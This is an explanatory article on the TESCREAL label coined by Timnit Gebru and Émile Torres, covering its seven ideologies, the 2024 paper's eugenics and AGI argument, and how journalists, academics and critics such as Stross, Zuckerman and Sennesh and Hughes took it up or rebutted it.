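# How the TESCREAL critique spread and was received in journalism, academia and policy disputes

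## What the label means and how it came into use

TESCREAL, pronounced "tess-cree-all", is an acronym for seven belief systems: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined it in 2023. They argue that the seven form an interconnected "bundle" descended from twentieth-century eugenics, and that this bundle explains why technology companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people across most intellectual tasks. Journalists, academics, religious writers and campaigners have since taken up the word. Some of the people it covers dismiss the idea as a conspiracy theory. Some accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, have adopted the word for themselves.

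### The seven beliefs

The letters are roughly in the order in which the beliefs appeared. The definitions below draw on the authors' explanations and on a glossary that Globaia, a campaign sympathetic to them, compiled from their paper.

- Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to re-engineer their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman": longer-lived, more intelligent, perhaps with new senses.
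- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, a libertarian one dating from the late 1980s, which looked to technology and free markets for growth without limit.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation that AI will start to improve itself in a runaway loop, overtake human intelligence and change the world faster than anyone can follow.
- Cosmism, in the modern form that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out in 2010, is the hope that our posthuman descendants will spread through space and re-engineer the universe itself.
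- Rationalism here means the outlook of the community around the website LessWrong, which tries to improve human reasoning and has long debated the dangers of AI (it is not the rationalism of Descartes).
- Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of doing the most good.
- Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, largely because far more people may live then than are alive now.

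The seven ideologies are not equally central to the label. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in Truthdig in June 2023, Torres called transhumanism the backbone of the bundle, described extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations on it, and conceded that extropianism is mostly defunct. Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, which attacks the whole concept, similarly treats cosmism as nearly a synonym for extropianism.

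Those four are harder to connect to the last three than to each other, because a person can want to reason well or give money to the poor without wanting to become posthuman. Gebru granted something like this in July 2023, in a public conversation with Torres that Truthdig published as *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* She said that the later ideologies in the acronym need not be transhumanist, but that the urge to maximise some quantity exists across all of them. Torres agreed that utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, had been hugely influential in these circles, and added that one can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian.

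### The two authors

Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when the company fired her after she refused to withdraw an unpublished article on the dangers of large language models, according to The Stanford Daily's *Utopia for Whom?* (2023). The next year she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She had earlier co-founded Black in AI, a nonprofit that works to make Black people in the field more visible. She works in AI ethics, a field of research and advocacy focused on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, exploitation and surveillance. In the Truthdig conversation, she recalled first hearing the argument that AI was humanity's most urgent problem more than ten years earlier. She found it ridiculous, but could then avoid the people who made it. By 2023 they funded much of the field, and she felt that they were preventing her from doing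 her job.

Torres once belonged to the movement they now criticize. They encountered transhumanism in the mid-2000s and at first disliked it. In the interview *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, they told R.U. Sirius that their second published paper was a critique of it. They then spent years among researchers who study existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and who later called themselves longtermists. Torres gives three reasons for leaving. They began to read scholars who were not white men, which made the movement's vision of the future seem impoverished. They studied population ethics and found the philosophical arguments for longtermism weaker than they had hoped. They also read about utopian movements that turned violent, many of which had combined a vision of a perfect future with the belief that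 the ends justify the means.

The acronym began as a convenience. Gebru had proposed a paper on eugenic thinking in the AGI movement, and Gebru and Torres kept having to stop and explain which movements each person belonged to. Torres gives the example of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He is a transhumanist, took part in the extropian movement in the 1990s, expects a singularity, was a close colleague of Goertzel, ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and helped to found longtermism. Torres said that repeating such a list for every person in the paper was unmanageable.

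### The paper's argument

Gebru and Torres set out the critique in full in *The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence*, published in the online journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They ask which ideologies drive the race to build AGI. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, explains that their evidence comes from the writings of the movement's leading figures, investigative reporting on its projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

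Gebru and Torres begin their argument by tracing the TESCREAL ideologies back to eugenics. In their account, the first wave consisted of Francis Galton and the eugenicists who followed him, who wanted to improve the "human stock" by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. They place transhumanism in a second wave, which they say began once genetic engineering and biotechnology made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. The biologist Julian Huxley links the two waves. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

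The paper adds evidence about present attitudes, since ancestry alone would not show what today's believers want. It cites the community's preoccupation with IQ and its support for Charles Murray, whose work on race and intelligence the authors regard as scientific racism. It also cites a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism tried out on people in the movement. According to one former member, the system gave points only for an IQ above 120.

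Gebru and Torres then turn from ancestry to shared people and institutions. Bostrom's career is one example, and funding provides others. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in the AI company DeepMind and helped found two organisations devoted to existential risk. Gebru and Torres also name several present and former billionaires, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and Sam Bankman-Fried, who together put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle's causes.

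Overlap of this kind is easy to document, but it is hard to show that the beliefs caused the work. Tallinn's investment shows that a believer helped to pay for the work, but others might have done it without the belief. In the Truthdig article, Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profit, and calls the bundle the other, "no less integral", part of the picture. The paper includes the caveat that not everyone who works towards AGI holds these views.

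Gebru and Torres's argument about utopia and apocalypse did the most to determine who falls under the label. They find the same prophecy across the bundle, that AGI will bring paradise if it is made well and kill everyone if it is made badly. Torres uses a calculation to show why the idea is persuasive. Bostrom estimated that the future could hold at least 10⁵⁸ digital people, while about 1.3 billion people now live in multidimensional poverty. An action that raised the chance of that future by one part in 10⁴⁰ would add 10¹⁸ expected lives, several hundred million times the number of people now in poverty. Anyone who accepts this calculation will put AGI ahead of poverty, because AGI could either bring about that future or prevent it.

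On this reading, accelerationists and "doomers" (a mostly derogatory name for people who expect advanced AI to cause catastrophe) want much the same future but disagree about how likely it is. The paper calls the two prophecies "two sides of the same coin". The label therefore covers people who want AGI stopped as well as people who want it soon. It also covers much of AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. The paper accuses companies of using the language of safety to escape blame for harm they have already done.

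A bridge or a drug has a stated use, and a tester can check whether it is fit for that use. Gebru and Torres conclude that trying to build a system meant to do anything at all is inherently unsafe, because nobody can write equivalent tests for it. They add that the attempt consumes a great deal of energy, relies on datasets too large for anyone to document properly, and exploits the workers who prepare the data. They argue that researchers should build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. The testing argument does not depend on the claimed descent from eugenics, so a reader could accept either one and reject the other.

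### From draft to journal

Gebru was making the case in public before the acronym circulated. On 15 February 2023 she spoke to about 150 people at Stanford. The Stanford Daily's report of the talk contains nearly all of the argument, including the roots in first-wave eugenics, the paired utopia and apocalypse, and the call for well-scoped systems, but not the word TESCREAL. The word began circulating in March 2023, through a draft of the paper and a social media thread in which Torres explained it. Journalists were using it by May. Torres's Truthdig article in mid-June listed four outlets that had used or looked into the word, and it described the paper as still unpublished.

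*First Monday* published the paper on 14 April 2024, about thirteen months after the thread, so much of the praise and criticism came from people who could not yet read it. Academics had no article to cite either. *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, published in September 2023, instead cites a video of a conference talk by Gebru on her work with Torres. The delay also explains why DAIR's *TESCREAL* page says that the pair coined the term in 2023 in a paper dated 2024.

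In 2023, people mostly had Torres's journalism, which is harsher than a journal article. In the June piece, Torres wrote, "The stench of eugenics is all over the TESCREAL community." Early critics were often answering writing like this, without the paper's full references or its concession about people who work on AGI but do not share the beliefs.

### Four ways of using the word

In the cases that follow, people repeatedly use the label in four ways: as a description, an accusation, a premise and a badge. An objection to one use may not apply to another.

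Writers use the label as a description when it is only shorthand for the seven beliefs. Reference works tend to use it this way. In *TESCREAL*, a later encyclopedia-style entry, Torres presents a "framework" for understanding the AGI race and dates the movement to the early 1990s. Even there, Torres also makes an argument, claiming to identify the race's root causes. The fair test of a descriptive use is whether the seven beliefs do go together.

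The label is used as an accusation. The Truthdig article says that TESCREALism "needs to be named, called out and criticized", and it introduces Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and the best-known doomer, as "the TESCREAList". It therefore matters a great deal how widely the word applies, but the people who coined it have not kept to one definition. The article at first reserves "TESCREAList" for someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later applies it to anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies. The published paper applies it to anyone who holds, or appears to endorse, any of the seven. The paper's definition would include a donor who follows effective altruists' advice on malaria charities and has no opinion about AI, but neither of the article's definitions would. That donor has good reason to object if the word also implies sympathy with eugenics.

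Other authors take the argument as settled and use the label as a premise. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, restates Gebru and Torres's account of the movement's eugenic roots and combines it with the theorist Sylvia Wynter's critique of the Western idea of "Man". It argues that the humanity which the bundle promises to liberate leaves out Black and marginalised people. When a claim is used as a premise, it can spread through a literature without anyone testing it again. A successful rebuttal would weaken the new argument more or less depending on what other support that argument has.

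The label serves as a badge when someone it was meant to criticise adopts it, accepting the description but dismissing the blame. For a while in 2023, the Twitter profile of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen read "cyberpunk activist; embracer of variance; TESCREAList". Torres reported the profile in the June article, so people were using the word both as a reproach and as a boast within about three months of the explanatory thread.

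## The first newspaper, magazine and film coverage

Journalists began to use the word TESCREAL in late April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, had recently published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The word entered the press through a long Business Insider profile of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published on 27 April. In it, Gebru and Torres, who had coined the word, urged Altman not to pursue the bundle's ideals.

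### Spring 2023: Troy and Ahuja

Four days later, Dave Troy published *Understanding TESCREAL*, an article devoted to the term, in The Washington Spectator, a small American political periodical. Troy wanted to explain why the views of prominent Silicon Valley figures such as Elon Musk were merging with those of the right, when the Valley had long leaned towards the Democrats. He attributed this to the seven beliefs. He said he had noticed the same overlaps independently, and thanked Gebru and Torres for the shorthand.

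Troy added his own argument about Russia. Gebru and Torres use "cosmism" for the modern version that Ben Goertzel set out in 2010, but Troy went back to the Russian thinkers Nikolai Fyodorov, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Vladimir Vernadsky, who hoped to settle space and, in some versions, raise the dead. He pointed out that the Russia scholar Marlène Laruelle opens her book on Russian nationalism with cosmism, and that Vladimir Putin's chief of staff admires Vernadsky's idea of a "global brain". From this he concluded that the TESCREAL ideologies are integral to Eurasianism, the doctrine that Russia leads a civilisation opposed to the Atlantic West, and he invited readers to judge the ideologies by their alignment with Putin's agenda.

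A shared reading list is weak support for this claim, and Troy offers no evidence that anyone in effective altruism or on LessWrong took up Russian politics along with Russian ideas about space. He also explains the R as the philosophical doctrine that reason is the source of knowledge, which Gebru and Torres don't mean by it. Troy had therefore given two of the seven terms different meanings less than two months after Torres explained the acronym online, and Spectator readers had no published definition to compare with his.

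Troy conceded that combining so many ideologies might seem "dangerously reductive", but he thought the pattern was too important to leave unnamed. He was already using the label both to describe what some rich men believed and to argue for distrusting AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, had both called for AI development to stop, and Troy wrote that the biggest risk from AI at that moment was that alarmists would use fear of it to force through sweeping policy changes.

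The Financial Times brought the word to a much larger and wealthier readership on 10 May, when its science commentator Anjana Ahuja wrote a column headed "We need to examine the beliefs of today's tech luminaries". She connected the bundle with Musk, his brain-implant company Neuralink and the investor Peter Thiel, and treated Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom as leading figures in it. She also passed on the complaint, central to AI ethics, that talk of far-off catastrophe distracts from the harm AI does now. Her headline is a call to scrutinize powerful people's beliefs, which is a more modest request than Troy's and easier to defend, because a reader can agree to it without accepting that the seven beliefs are one thing.

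### What the coiners wrote themselves

Torres wrote two of the best-known articles from that first summer, so they are not independent coverage. Salon published the first on 11 June, under a headline with a question about what the "tech-bros" were worried about and the answer "It's not you and me". Torres explained the idea behind that headline in the second, the Truthdig article of 15 June. It said that a longtermist would consider the loss of trillions of future people the worst thing about extinction, and the deaths of the eight billion now alive a distant second.

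The Truthdig article's setting partly explains its tone. Truthdig's publisher told the audience at a live event with Gebru and Torres that the two came up with the acronym while Torres was curating a series for the site called "Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century". Readers therefore met TESCREAL as part of a series on eugenics. Torres was open about the purpose, writing of "a moral obligation to educate people" about a movement Torres had once belonged to.

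In Truthdig, Torres also named Musk, Altman and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The article listed Bostrom, Yudkowsky, William MacAskill (the Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism), the futurist Ray Kurzweil, Jaan Tallinn and Luke Muehlhauser, who had worked with Yudkowsky on AI safety, as well. Most of these are thinkers or funders, and several would be unfamiliar to a general reader.

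Torres's list of outlets that had already used the word is good evidence that editors found it interesting. But the articles all trace back to the same two people, so they are not independent evidence that the bundle exists.

News reporters, unlike columnists, tended to present the idea as other people's view. When a prominent "doomer" became an adviser to Musk's new company xAI in July 2023, Sharon Goldman of VentureBeat reported on AI experts who objected to the company's focus on extinction and linked xAI and other laboratories to the TESCREAL movements.

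### The firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, but he returned within days. The affair gave journalists a reason to explain to general readers what the people who run AI companies believe. Business Insider mentioned the board's supposed sympathies in a 23 November article about Black Twitter users who wondered how a Black woman in Altman's place would have fared. A week later, Alexandre Piquard argued in Le Monde that the doomers had lost a battle, and quoted Gebru's description of the quarrel as a secular religion that sells both utopia and apocalypse.

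The fullest treatment came in January 2024 from Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar and columnist for the British monthly Prospect. He began with the boardroom, writing that some directors thought AI might destroy humanity and that the accelerationists opposed them because they thought faster AI would save lives. He then went through the seven beliefs in order and mentioned that Andreessen had adopted the label. Zuckerman thought the argument between the two camps would look esoteric or simply mad without this background.

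He acknowledged that he was using the term "in the same spirit" as Gebru and Torres, who had coined it as a criticism. He nonetheless wrote that both camps sincerely believed they were acting for the good of countless people. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), the Harvard research centre where he is a faculty associate, highlighted that sentence when it recommended the column to its readers.

Zuckerman objected to the TESCREAL bundle on the grounds that people are poor at solving problems far from their own experience. He pointed to the history of international development, which is full of solutions that failed when outsiders carried them from one country to another. By this reasoning, someone who misjudges a village on another continent should be modest about the year 3000. He preferred to look at what AI systems were already learning from. The Washington Post and the Allen Institute for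 AI had analysed a training collection drawn from 15 million websites and found patents, Wikipedia and English-language newspapers among its main sources. Zuckerman took this as a strong bias towards rich countries, especially America and Britain. His argument doesn't depend on the TESCREAL grouping, since it applies equally to longtermists with no connection to transhumanism.

The firing is also an awkward case for the label, because it covers both the directors who removed Altman and the people who wanted him back. The label identifies what the two sides had in common but doesn't explain why they fell out, so Zuckerman had to use the other pair of words for that. Even those may not fit, because the board said it removed Altman for not being consistently candid with it, a complaint that directors of any company might make.

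### Charles Stross and the billionaires' science fiction

The article that drew the most direct replies was by the British science-fiction writer Charles Stross. His novel *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of a family through the singularity, with uploaded minds and a solar system largely rebuilt as computing hardware. In November 2023 he gave a talk in Stuttgart called "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus". According to the blog post *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023), this was a couple of weeks after the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The talk's title comes from a joke by the game designer Alex Blechman, in which an author invents a "Torment Nexus" as a warning and a technology company proudly announces that it has built one.

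Stross reworked the talk into an opinion piece, which Scientific American published on 20 December under a headline calling for technology billionaires to stop trying to make their childhood reading real. He begins with what they spend their money on. Musk wants to colonise Mars, while Jeff Bezos prefers giant habitats in orbit. Thiel pays for research into AI, longer life and floating cities, and Mark Zuckerberg spent $10 billion on a virtual world taken from a Neal Stephenson novel. By Stross's count, these four and Andreessen together have more than half a trillion dollars to spend on things they read about as teenagers. He calls the ideology behind these projects TESCREAL and credits Gebru and Torres with warning about it.

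Stross then traces the ideology's origins through the history of science fiction, the genre he writes in. Hugo Gernsback, who founded *Amazing Stories* in 1926, published fiction that combined the American dream of getting rich with faith in technical solutions and a liking for frontier conquest. John W. Campbell, who edited *Astounding Science Fiction* from 1937 to 1971 and published Robert Heinlein and Isaac Asimov, was in Stross's words "racist, sexist and a red-baiter". Russian cosmism added a destiny in which humans settle Mars and then the galaxy, and live for ever. Stross thinks a destiny on that scale attracts billionaires because it makes their enrichment look like a service to humanity.

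Finally, Stross argues that science fiction novelists reuse what earlier writers left them because they earn a living by pleasing readers who already know what to expect. He compares the genre to a language model trained on the output of other language models. In his view, any accurate prediction in science fiction is luck, and anyone who treats it as a plan is copying the prejudices of long-dead magazine editors.

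Stross says that effective altruism and longtermism both put a better world centuries from now ahead of relief for people suffering today. That is fair to say of some longtermists, but much of effective altruism consists of giving money to health charities in poor countries. The critique had been aimed largely at the intellectuals of the existential-risk movement. Stross mentions none of the philosophers and instead criticizes five very rich men. Two of them, Bezos and Zuckerberg, had little to do with the movement and do not appear in Torres's Truthdig article.

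James Pethokoukis, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, replied to Stross on its website on 6 January 2024. In "Billionaires Dreaming Of a Sci-Fi Future Is a Good Thing", he argued mainly that the people Stross attacked have significantly advanced society. In an earlier column for The Week, *How Silicon Valley can take us to the stars*, he had defended private spaceflight as a way to reach the riches of the solar system and protect against asteroids, and teased Senator Bernie Sanders that billionaires "aren't all bad". His book *The Conservative Futurist* is part of the same campaign. Lindsey (2024), in *How to create the sci-fi world we were promised, with James Pethokoukis*, introduces the book with the story of a post-war America that expected moon bases and limitless nuclear power, then lost confidence in the 1970s as growth slowed and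 people began to worry about overpopulation and pollution.

Pethokoukis fears a society that has stopped imagining ambitious futures, so he judges the people who do imagine them by what they build. Stross worries that a few men have enough money to impose their vision of the future on eight billion people. Cheap rockets would strongly support Pethokoukis's case but barely affect Stross's complaint, because a man can build excellent rockets and still have too much power over what they are used for. Stross also calls the visions themselves harmful, and the billionaires' record does count against that claim. He lists their projects and the literary origins of those projects, but says very little about whom a Mars colony or longer life would hurt.

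The economics writer Noah Smith criticized this weakness in *In defense of science fiction*, which responds to Stross and to Tyler Austin Harper, a literature professor who had made a similar attack on the genre. Smith finds two separate arguments in Stross's article. The first is the Torment Nexus argument, that billionaires have mistaken warnings for instructions. Smith goes through Stross's examples and finds hardly any warnings among them, because science fiction usually presents space settlement and long life as good things. The second is that the billionaires absorbed the right-wing values of Gernsback and Campbell. This is nearly the opposite complaint, since it implies that they understood what they read.

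Stross could reply that a reader may miss the warnings in some books and absorb the politics of others. It is harder for him to answer Smith's question of whether right-wing billionaires get their politics from right-wing science fiction or like it because it matches their views. Smith leans towards the second answer, since anyone who reads widely in the genre will read Ursula K. Le Guin as well as Heinlein. Stross's own evidence supports the same answer. He mentions that Musk names his landing barges after spaceships in Iain M. Banks's novels, and that those novels describe a socialist utopia. If readers got their politics from fiction, Banks should have had some effect on Musk, but Musk seems to have taken only the names.

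Stross is more reliable as a witness. In 2025, for the twentieth anniversary of *Accelerando*, he told AFP, the French news agency, that one of his inspirations had been the Extropians mailing list, where libertarian-minded technologists discussed self-improving AI, the singularity, freezing bodies for later revival, and space colonies. He believes that Kurzweil "strip-mined" those conversations for his books. Stross was reading the list years before the acronym existed, and his recollection supports the claim that the movements behind its first few letters belong together. It is weaker evidence for including effective altruism and longtermism, which came later. In the same interview, he described TESCREAL as what happens when clever former Christians reinvent religion, and said he was writing a story in which humanity's distant descendants fight holy wars over it.

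### The label in 2024

By the following year, some writers were using the word with little explanation, as one of several loosely interchangeable names for the politics of rich people in California. In February, in a New Republic article about technology investors' plans for San Francisco, Gil Duran listed it with "authoritarian technocracy" and "techno-optimism" as terms used for a new ideology among those investors. In May, Camille Sojit Pejcha described TESCREAL in Document Journal, a fashion and culture magazine, as a means for the technology elite to concentrate power.

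In July 2024, MIT Technology Review published Will Douglas Heaven's *What is AI?*, a very long article about why nobody can agree on what the technology is. It treats the name-calling as part of its subject. Heaven describes Gebru as a member of "a vocal anti-hype lobby", alongside Gary Marcus, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna. He reports her and Torres's case, including the charge that visions of the far future distract from present harm, as one side of a dispute. He also spoke at length to people on the other side, including Chris Olah of Anthropic and Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft, whose team had claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4.

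Torres wrote in Truthdig that Goertzel, a former extropian, had named "artificial general intelligence", which would tie the name of the goal to the bundle. Heaven credits the term to Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who told him that it was more of an aspiration and that he had not had an especially clear definition in mind. The two accounts are compatible, as Legg suggested the phrase and Goertzel put it on the cover of a book. But Heaven's account shows a researcher looking for a livelier name for a dull field, a detail missing from the Truthdig account.

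Three weeks later, on 2 August, the French satirical weekly Charlie Hebdo published an article by Lorraine Redaud whose headline called TESCREAL the futurist ideology spreading among Silicon Valley's elites. She counted Altman, Musk and Thiel among its followers. Gebru and Torres had described a bundle of ideologies, but the headline referred to just one. A few days later, the American election campaign prompted an article in The Hollywood Reporter by Benjamin Svetkey about the hostility between Hollywood and the technology executives who backed Donald Trump. He described the executives as wanting to sweep away regulators who stood between them and a technological paradise.

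John Ganz's *Blood and the Machine* quotes the right-wing writer Richard Hanania, who used the acronym to explain the politics of the technology right and judged Gebru and Torres "generally correct", though easy to mock. Ganz, who is on the left, calls the acronym "unfortunate" and Hanania an open racist. Hanania's agreement lends some support to the claim that the beliefs go together, because he had no wish to help Gebru and Torres, who coined the acronym.

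### What became of the eugenics claim

For Gebru and Torres the descent from eugenics is the centre of the argument, and it is in the title of their paper. In Truthdig, Torres supported it with a passage in which Bostrom considers that people of high intellectual achievement seem in some places to have fewer children, and that over a long time humanity might become "less brainy but more fertile". Bostrom listed this among the existential risks. It is the sort of evidence a newspaper could easily have checked and argued over. (A reporter who did so would have found that Bostrom went on to say that measured IQs had been rising, and that he expected other developments to make the matter moot.)

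Hardly any of the early coverage discussed the claimed line of descent from eugenics. Troy gave eugenics one sentence, reporting that "some suggest" arguments about superintelligence mirror race science and eugenics "even as others reject such charges". That sentence concerns how doomers rank minds and leaves out Francis Galton, Julian Huxley and the whole line of descent. Stross attributed the influence to pulp science fiction magazines instead, writing of "the eugenics that was pervasive in the genre until the 1980s". Zuckerman did not mention eugenics.

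Other writers went further than Torres, so the claim did not steadily weaken as it spread. Pejcha, and Wessel van Rensburg in the South African weekly Vrye Weekblad, traced the beliefs to earlier philosophies that people had used to justify mass murder and genocide. AFP was the most careful, and in a 2025 report on Stross it attributed the claim to a 2024 paper by Gebru and Torres. Journalists writing in 2023 did not yet have that paper to quote, so leaving the claim out may have been prudent.

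The Guardian came closest to testing the critique. In June 2024 Jason Wilson and Ali Winston reported that the administrators of FTX's bankruptcy were trying to recover about $5 million. They said the money had gone to a nonprofit and helped to secure a former hotel used for rationalist, effective altruist and longtermist events. The guests at one conference there included a self-described "liberal eugenicist", and the reporters described several speakers' racist and misogynistic connections. This is better evidence than anything about Huxley of whom some people in the movement associate with today, but a guest list cannot show what most effective altruists think, let alone why OpenAI is building AGI.

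The people being criticised rarely got to respond. Troy, Stross and Zuckerman quote nobody responding to the label, and Torres quotes the accused only from their own writings and posts. This is normal for opinion writing, but it meant that a reader in 2023 could read in several respectable publications that effective altruists belonged to a dangerous movement without hearing from one who disagreed. In a partial exception, the politics writer Danyl McLauchlan told Radio New Zealand's Saturday programme in July 2024 that some people in these groups do want to engineer superhumans, but that effective altruists mostly want to help the poor and are astounded to be accused of belonging to a malevolent eugenics conspiracy.

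### Radio, film and books from 2025

Trump's return to office in January 2025, with Musk at his side, prompted further use of the label. Eight days after the inauguration CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, published "The 'dangerous' promise of a techno-utopian future", by Naheed Mustafa, for its programme *Ideas*. By then Gebru and Torres were arguing that the new presidency served the bundle's aims, mainly through Musk. Troy had started his 2023 article from a suspicion that Silicon Valley was moving right. The election made that suspicion look far-sighted, whatever the merits of what he wrote about Putin.

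The eugenics claim reached film in Valerie Veatch's documentary *Ghost in the Machine*, which premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2026. Veatch connects the history of AI with eugenics and race science, so her subject is closer to that of Gebru and Torres's paper than most of the newspaper articles are. Her subject is still slightly different, because Galton's followers helped create the measurement of intelligence, and a film-maker can trace their influence into computer science without covering longtermists or the readers of LessWrong. A viewer who accepts the film's account of where the idea of "intelligence" came from would still need separate reasons to accept the TESCREAL bundle.

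Three books published in 2025 cover much of the same ground without relying on the acronym for their arguments. In *More Everything Forever*, Adam Becker, a science writer who trained as an astrophysicist, attacks the billionaires' plans chiefly by asking whether they would work, a question that doesn't depend on where the ideas came from. According to Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*, he thinks that models trained on more and more AI-generated text could collapse into nonsense, and that the promise of a science-fiction future distracts people from global warming, inequality and nuclear war. On the programme StarTalk, he described obstacles to Musk's hope of a million people on Mars by 2050, including radiation and toxic perchlorates in the soil. He also complained, much as Stross had, that technology executives read warnings as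 blueprints.

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* is a history of OpenAI by a reporter who has covered the company for years and interviewed many people who worked there. She calls the factions inside it "boomers" and "doomers". She describes beliefs that Gebru and Torres would put in the TESCREAL bundle, but her reporting lets her show particular people acting on those beliefs, or acting from ambition and rivalry. Readers need that evidence to judge how far the beliefs drive the work.

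*The AI Con*, by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, has much closer ties to the source of the critique. Hanna is director of research at DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, and Gebru's praise appears on the book's cover, so their agreement with her adds little independent support. The book does show how far the doomers' vocabulary had spread. It describes a private forum on AI in the United States Senate, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened the discussion by asking those present, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, for their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the odds they gave to catastrophe and to a good outcome.

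## Two rebuttals from people the label names

Journalists seldom asked the people the label names for a reply, but those people could publish replies in their own outlets. In June 2023 Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing from the transhumanist left, called the critique a conspiracy theory. A year later the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan agreed that the label explains something about Silicon Valley but objected to nearly every claim Torres had based on it.

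### The charge from the transhumanist left

Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a "technoprogressive" group that combines support for human enhancement with left-wing politics. Sennesh is a researcher who by 2025 held a postdoctoral post at Vanderbilt University. Their essay, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", appeared the same month as Torres's Truthdig article. They said they shared some of the criticisms of the seven beliefs, and certainly the criticisms of the elites in question.

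Sennesh and Hughes describe Gebru and Torres's theory as the claim that a cabal of Silicon Valley elites, along with a worldwide network of companies, universities and nonprofits, promotes a toxic and reactionary bundle of ideas. They say the critics then try to "connect the dots" between people who advocate these ideas and eugenics, racism and right-wing politics. Sennesh and Hughes regard this as an old style of analysis that always misleads. They argue that a better history would show that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing and that some of their tenets are incompatible. They also thought that wholesale condemnation had done harm by discouraging thinking about the future just when people needed to decide what to do about new technologies, and that the left needed a futurism of its own.

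The progressive wings are a good answer to Dave Troy, who had used the bundle to explain Silicon Valley's turn to the right, but a weaker one to Gebru and Torres. A socialist who wants to become posthuman is still a transhumanist, and ideas with a common origin can have left-wing supporters.

Sennesh and Hughes borrowed one of their sharpest lines from *Against TESCREALISM* (2023), a post by a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. The line mocks the idea that everyone who thinks hard about the future must meet in "secret bars" to plot the creation of unimaginable numbers of digital minds. The post partly attacked Troy's article, but it also went through the reasons Torres had given on social media for grouping the seven beliefs: that they come out of eugenics, that their followers overlap, that they all promise a technological utopia, and that they have great influence in AI.

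The blogger complains that anyone can discredit a target by inventing a category that contains both the target and something worse. Some opponents of democracy, for example, group it with fascism and communism as "Demotism", meaning rule in the name of the people, and then count the deaths across the category. The blogger doesn't think that two movements often mingling justifies grouping them together and smearing both. The blogger also rejects influence in AI as a justification, since Democratic politics are no doubt influential there too, and asks whether they also belong in the bundle.

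The comparison with "Demotism" works only if the grouping is arbitrary. Gebru and Torres can point to people who held several of the seven beliefs at once, worked together and took ideas from one another. Democrats and fascists have less in common than that. Bentham's Bulldog has a stronger rebuttal in the counterexample of Brian Tomasik, a writer in the effective altruism movement. Tomasik mainly wants to prevent extreme suffering, and opposes both creating digital minds and colonising the universe. Torres has since written that all TESCREALists share "more or less the exact same vision of the future". Tomasik's views refute that claim if anyone who belongs to one of the seven movements is a TESCREAList. If only people who share the vision count, the claim is true by definition, so it isn't evidence of what effective altruists believe.

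### Does the critique need a plot?

Sennesh and Hughes's essay got a mixed reception even among people it might have pleased. The person who posted excerpts on the Effective Altruism Forum found it too harsh on effective altruism and longtermism. Another reader there accused Sennesh and Hughes of using "conspiracy theorists" in bad faith. This reader agreed that including cosmism was a stretch, but thought the overlaps between the other groups were obvious, and said that all of the labels would fit Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Every political movement loosely groups its opponents into unflattering categories, and doing so is different from accusing them of a plot.

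Strictly defined, a conspiracy theory explains events by a group's secret, coordinated action. Gebru and Torres have to show that the people who fund and build AGI hold related beliefs and that those beliefs affect what they build, which requires neither secrecy nor coordination. Max Weber similarly argued that Calvinism helped form the habits of early capitalism, without alleging a plot by Calvinists.

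Anyone can also look up the evidence. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?*, a later defence posted on LessWrong and elsewhere, Torres relies on published manifestos and well-known careers. Yudkowsky and Ray Kurzweil were both part of the extropian movement. They and Peter Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, a conference series that helped DeepMind get its first funding from Thiel. Yudkowsky hired Ben Goertzel, the founder of modern cosmism, at his Singularity Institute, and Shane Legg had worked for Goertzel before co-founding DeepMind. Such connections are ordinary in a small intellectual scene. Conspirators also need a shared goal, and Gebru and Torres apply the label to two camps that attack each other in public.

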